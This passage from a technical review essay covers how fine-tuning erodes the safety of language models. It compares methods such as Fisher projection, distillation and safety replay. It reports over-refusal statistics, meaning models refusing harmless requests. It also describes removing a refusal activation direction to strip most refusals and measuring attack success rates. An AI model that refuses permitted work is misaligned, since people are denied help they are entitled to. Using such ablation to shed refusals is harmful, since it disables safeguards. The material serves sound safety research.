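As the protection gets stricter, each additional point of safety reduces task performance more, as the quadratic model predicts. Most of the protection reduces task performance only slightly, but the last 0.7 points of safety reduce it more than the 2.4 points before them.

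Another result doesn't fit the model. Strict projection gave a safety score of 79.6 and a task score of 58.3, while a version that allowed some movement along the protected directions in less sensitive layers gave 82.4 and 60.8. If the Fisher matrix were accurate, allowing more of this movement couldn't improve safety. Perhaps blocking those directions forced task learning into other sensitive directions that the estimate had missed. The absolute scores also call for some caution. The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, so a score of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74% even if the other two are perfect, which seems high for a model of this size and age.

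A limit calculated at the aligned weights also becomes less accurate as training moves the model. Springer and colleagues argue against fixed subspaces for this reason. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) describes the same problem outside safety, where even a full Fisher matrix stored at the old weights matches the local curvature less and less. *PLATE* (2026) adds that any protected subspace contains estimation error from the start.

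Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring the sensitive directions again as the model learns. SafeAnchor does this after each subject, and without this step its final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Its task score was also slightly lower, 61.0 instead of 61.4, so the outdated directions protected less without allowing more learning. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* re-estimates its protected subspace periodically for the same reason. Because the geometry moves, good protection takes more computation, but this doesn't by itself show that the model must give up either safety or learning. Adding each new set of directions to the old ones could eventually leave too little room for learning, though Guo, Wu and Yiu saw no sign of this after five subjects.

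Small losses of safety can add up over successive tasks. If k tasks each push the weights equally far along the same sensitive direction, the total loss of safety is k² times that of one task. To keep the total under a fixed cap, each task can move the weights only 1/k as far as a single task could. If the tasks instead push in perpendicular sensitive directions of equal curvature, the total grows only in proportion to k, and each task can move the weights 1/√k as far.

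In the SafeAnchor experiments, plain LoRA lowered the safety score by 13.1 points on the first subject, 16.8 on the second and 17.9 on the third. Repeated pushes in one direction would make the increases in safety loss grow in the ratio 1:3:5. The compounding here looks milder, although a score based partly on refusals needn't follow the loss. With SafeAnchor, the score still declined, but more slowly, reaching 81.6 after five subjects.

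In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on code, German news summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. Depending on the order, Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, and Llama was least safe when the science questions came last. In one Mistral run, a final round of code training lowered the ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%, so later tasks can undo some of the earlier damage.

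The clearest hard limit comes from tasks that require the model to answer requests it used to refuse. A security company may want working exploits for known software flaws, and a toxicology service may need details of lethal doses. If the safety data contains the same requests with refusals, the two aims conflict on those prompts, whatever the shape of the loss landscape, and the developer has to decide whether the model should answer or refuse. One way to avoid the conflict is to change the prompts, for example by adding a system prompt that identifies an authorised setting. The model can then answer in that setting and refuse elsewhere, provided it learns the distinction reliably and users cannot imitate the authorised prompt.

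School maths problems involve no such conflict, so the harm that benign fine-tuning does to refusals isn't evidence of a global limit. The experiments with good retention suggest that the local limit is often loose too.

### Learning with almost no loss of safety

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of using the same 500 extra prompts, 350 harmful and 150 harmless but worded to look suspicious. Supervised replay trained the model on supplied refusals and helpful answers. Distillation trained it to match the original model's scores for every possible next token. The table shows Llama-3-8B after all three tasks. "Over-refusal" is the percentage of harmless requests the model refused, on a difficult test and an easier one.

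| Training | ASR | Over-refusal, difficult | Over-refusal, easier | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% | 52.8 |
| With distillation | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% | 53.9 |
| With supervised replay | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 53.4 |
| With both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% | 53.7 |

Distillation held the ASR at about its original level, and the model learned code as well as it did without any protection. Any learning lost to keeping the model safe was too small to measure on this task. The three tasks may have caused so little cumulative damage because distillation always matched the model to the original. SafeAnchor's additional penalty instead compares each model with the one before it, which allows a small loss of safety at every stage.

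Distillation also preserved the original model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, which the code score does not measure. Ordinary training had cut refusals of difficult harmless requests from 72.4% to 11.1%, and distillation brought nearly all of them back. Distillation is also less attractive for a model that starts out unsafe. Mistral's attack success rate was 52.1% before training and 46.7% with distillation. Supervised replay lowered it to 1.0% but raised over-refusal on the difficult test from 13.0% to 66.4%.

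The training method may affect safety as much as the task does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an automatic correctness check, improved task performance while maintaining safety. It also proves that safety doesn't decline if the reward and safety are statistically independent and training penalises divergence from the original model.

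A standard result makes the reason clear. With such a penalty, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If S is an answer's safety, the new average safety is

average of S·e^(r/β) ÷ average of e^(r/β),

with both averages taken over the original model's answers. If S and r are independent, the top line is the average of S times the average of e^(r/β), and the result is just the original average safety. This describes an ideal output distribution. Real training changes weights that all prompts share, so it can still disturb refusals on prompts that earned no reward.

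*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* argues that poor training settings may also account for some of the apparent trade-off between safety and task performance. In the quadratic model, a badly tuned run ends with a worse combination of the two than the best achievable one, so better settings can improve safety without reducing task performance.

Successful repairs give a more direct argument against a global limit. If a repaired model refuses harmful requests and still performs the task, then some setting of the weights allows both. The single-refusal repair in *Safety at One Shot* achieved this for a Llama model trained on summarisation. Repairs can also lower task performance. In SafeAnchor, 200 steps of safety retraining recovered 2.7 points of safety, and a further 200 recovered only 0.2 more while lowering the task score by 0.4.

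There may be many such settings, because a model with billions of weights can produce nearly the same behaviour in different ways. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that models can refuse through more than one internal mechanism. They extracted the activation direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts in each Llama model and removed it. Removing it eliminated 71% of refusals in the distilled model but only 6% in the one trained with supervised replay, although both had refused nearly all harmful prompts beforehand. The replay model may have depended on a different direction or on several. Either way, a model doesn't need to keep the original refusal direction to keep refusing.

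### Behaviour outside the constraint

The Fisher matrix depends on the prompts used to compute it, so a constraint built from refusals protects only refusals. Suppose that in the two-weight example honesty is sensitive to the first weight, with a curvature of 100. Projection moves the weights by (1, 0), which leaves refusals intact but adds 50 to the loss on honesty. Learning without the constraint would add the same amount, so the constraint does not protect honesty. Adding honesty to the constraint would block both weights and stop the learning. A real model has far more directions in which it can learn, but each protected behaviour can still remove some of them.

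*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes models that became less accurate and more inclined to agree with users after being trained to be friendlier. A test of refusals alone could miss both side effects.

Even the behaviour a constraint targets may be protected only on familiar examples. *Selective Generalization* reports that models overfitted to a proxy set of alignment data while their wider alignment got worse. Weighting the proxy data heavily enough to prevent this made the models worse at the task. In the Llama experiments with both kinds of replay, the ASR fell well below the original model's on HarmBench, the main set of harmful prompts, but ended slightly above it on another set (4.7%, up from 4.1%).

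A limit on average safety loss can also miss a severe failure on a single prompt. If the average over 100 prompts is allowed to rise by 0.05, the loss may rise slightly on every prompt, or it may rise by 5 on one prompt and stay the same on the other 99. On that prompt, a 95% chance of refusing would fall to about 0.6%. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) instead limits the fraction of safety examples that may deteriorate by more than a set amount. In its tests on harmful fine-tuning, this worked better than existing methods across three models and three tasks. The limit still covers only the examples in the safety set, so a developer has to choose them with the model's users in mind.
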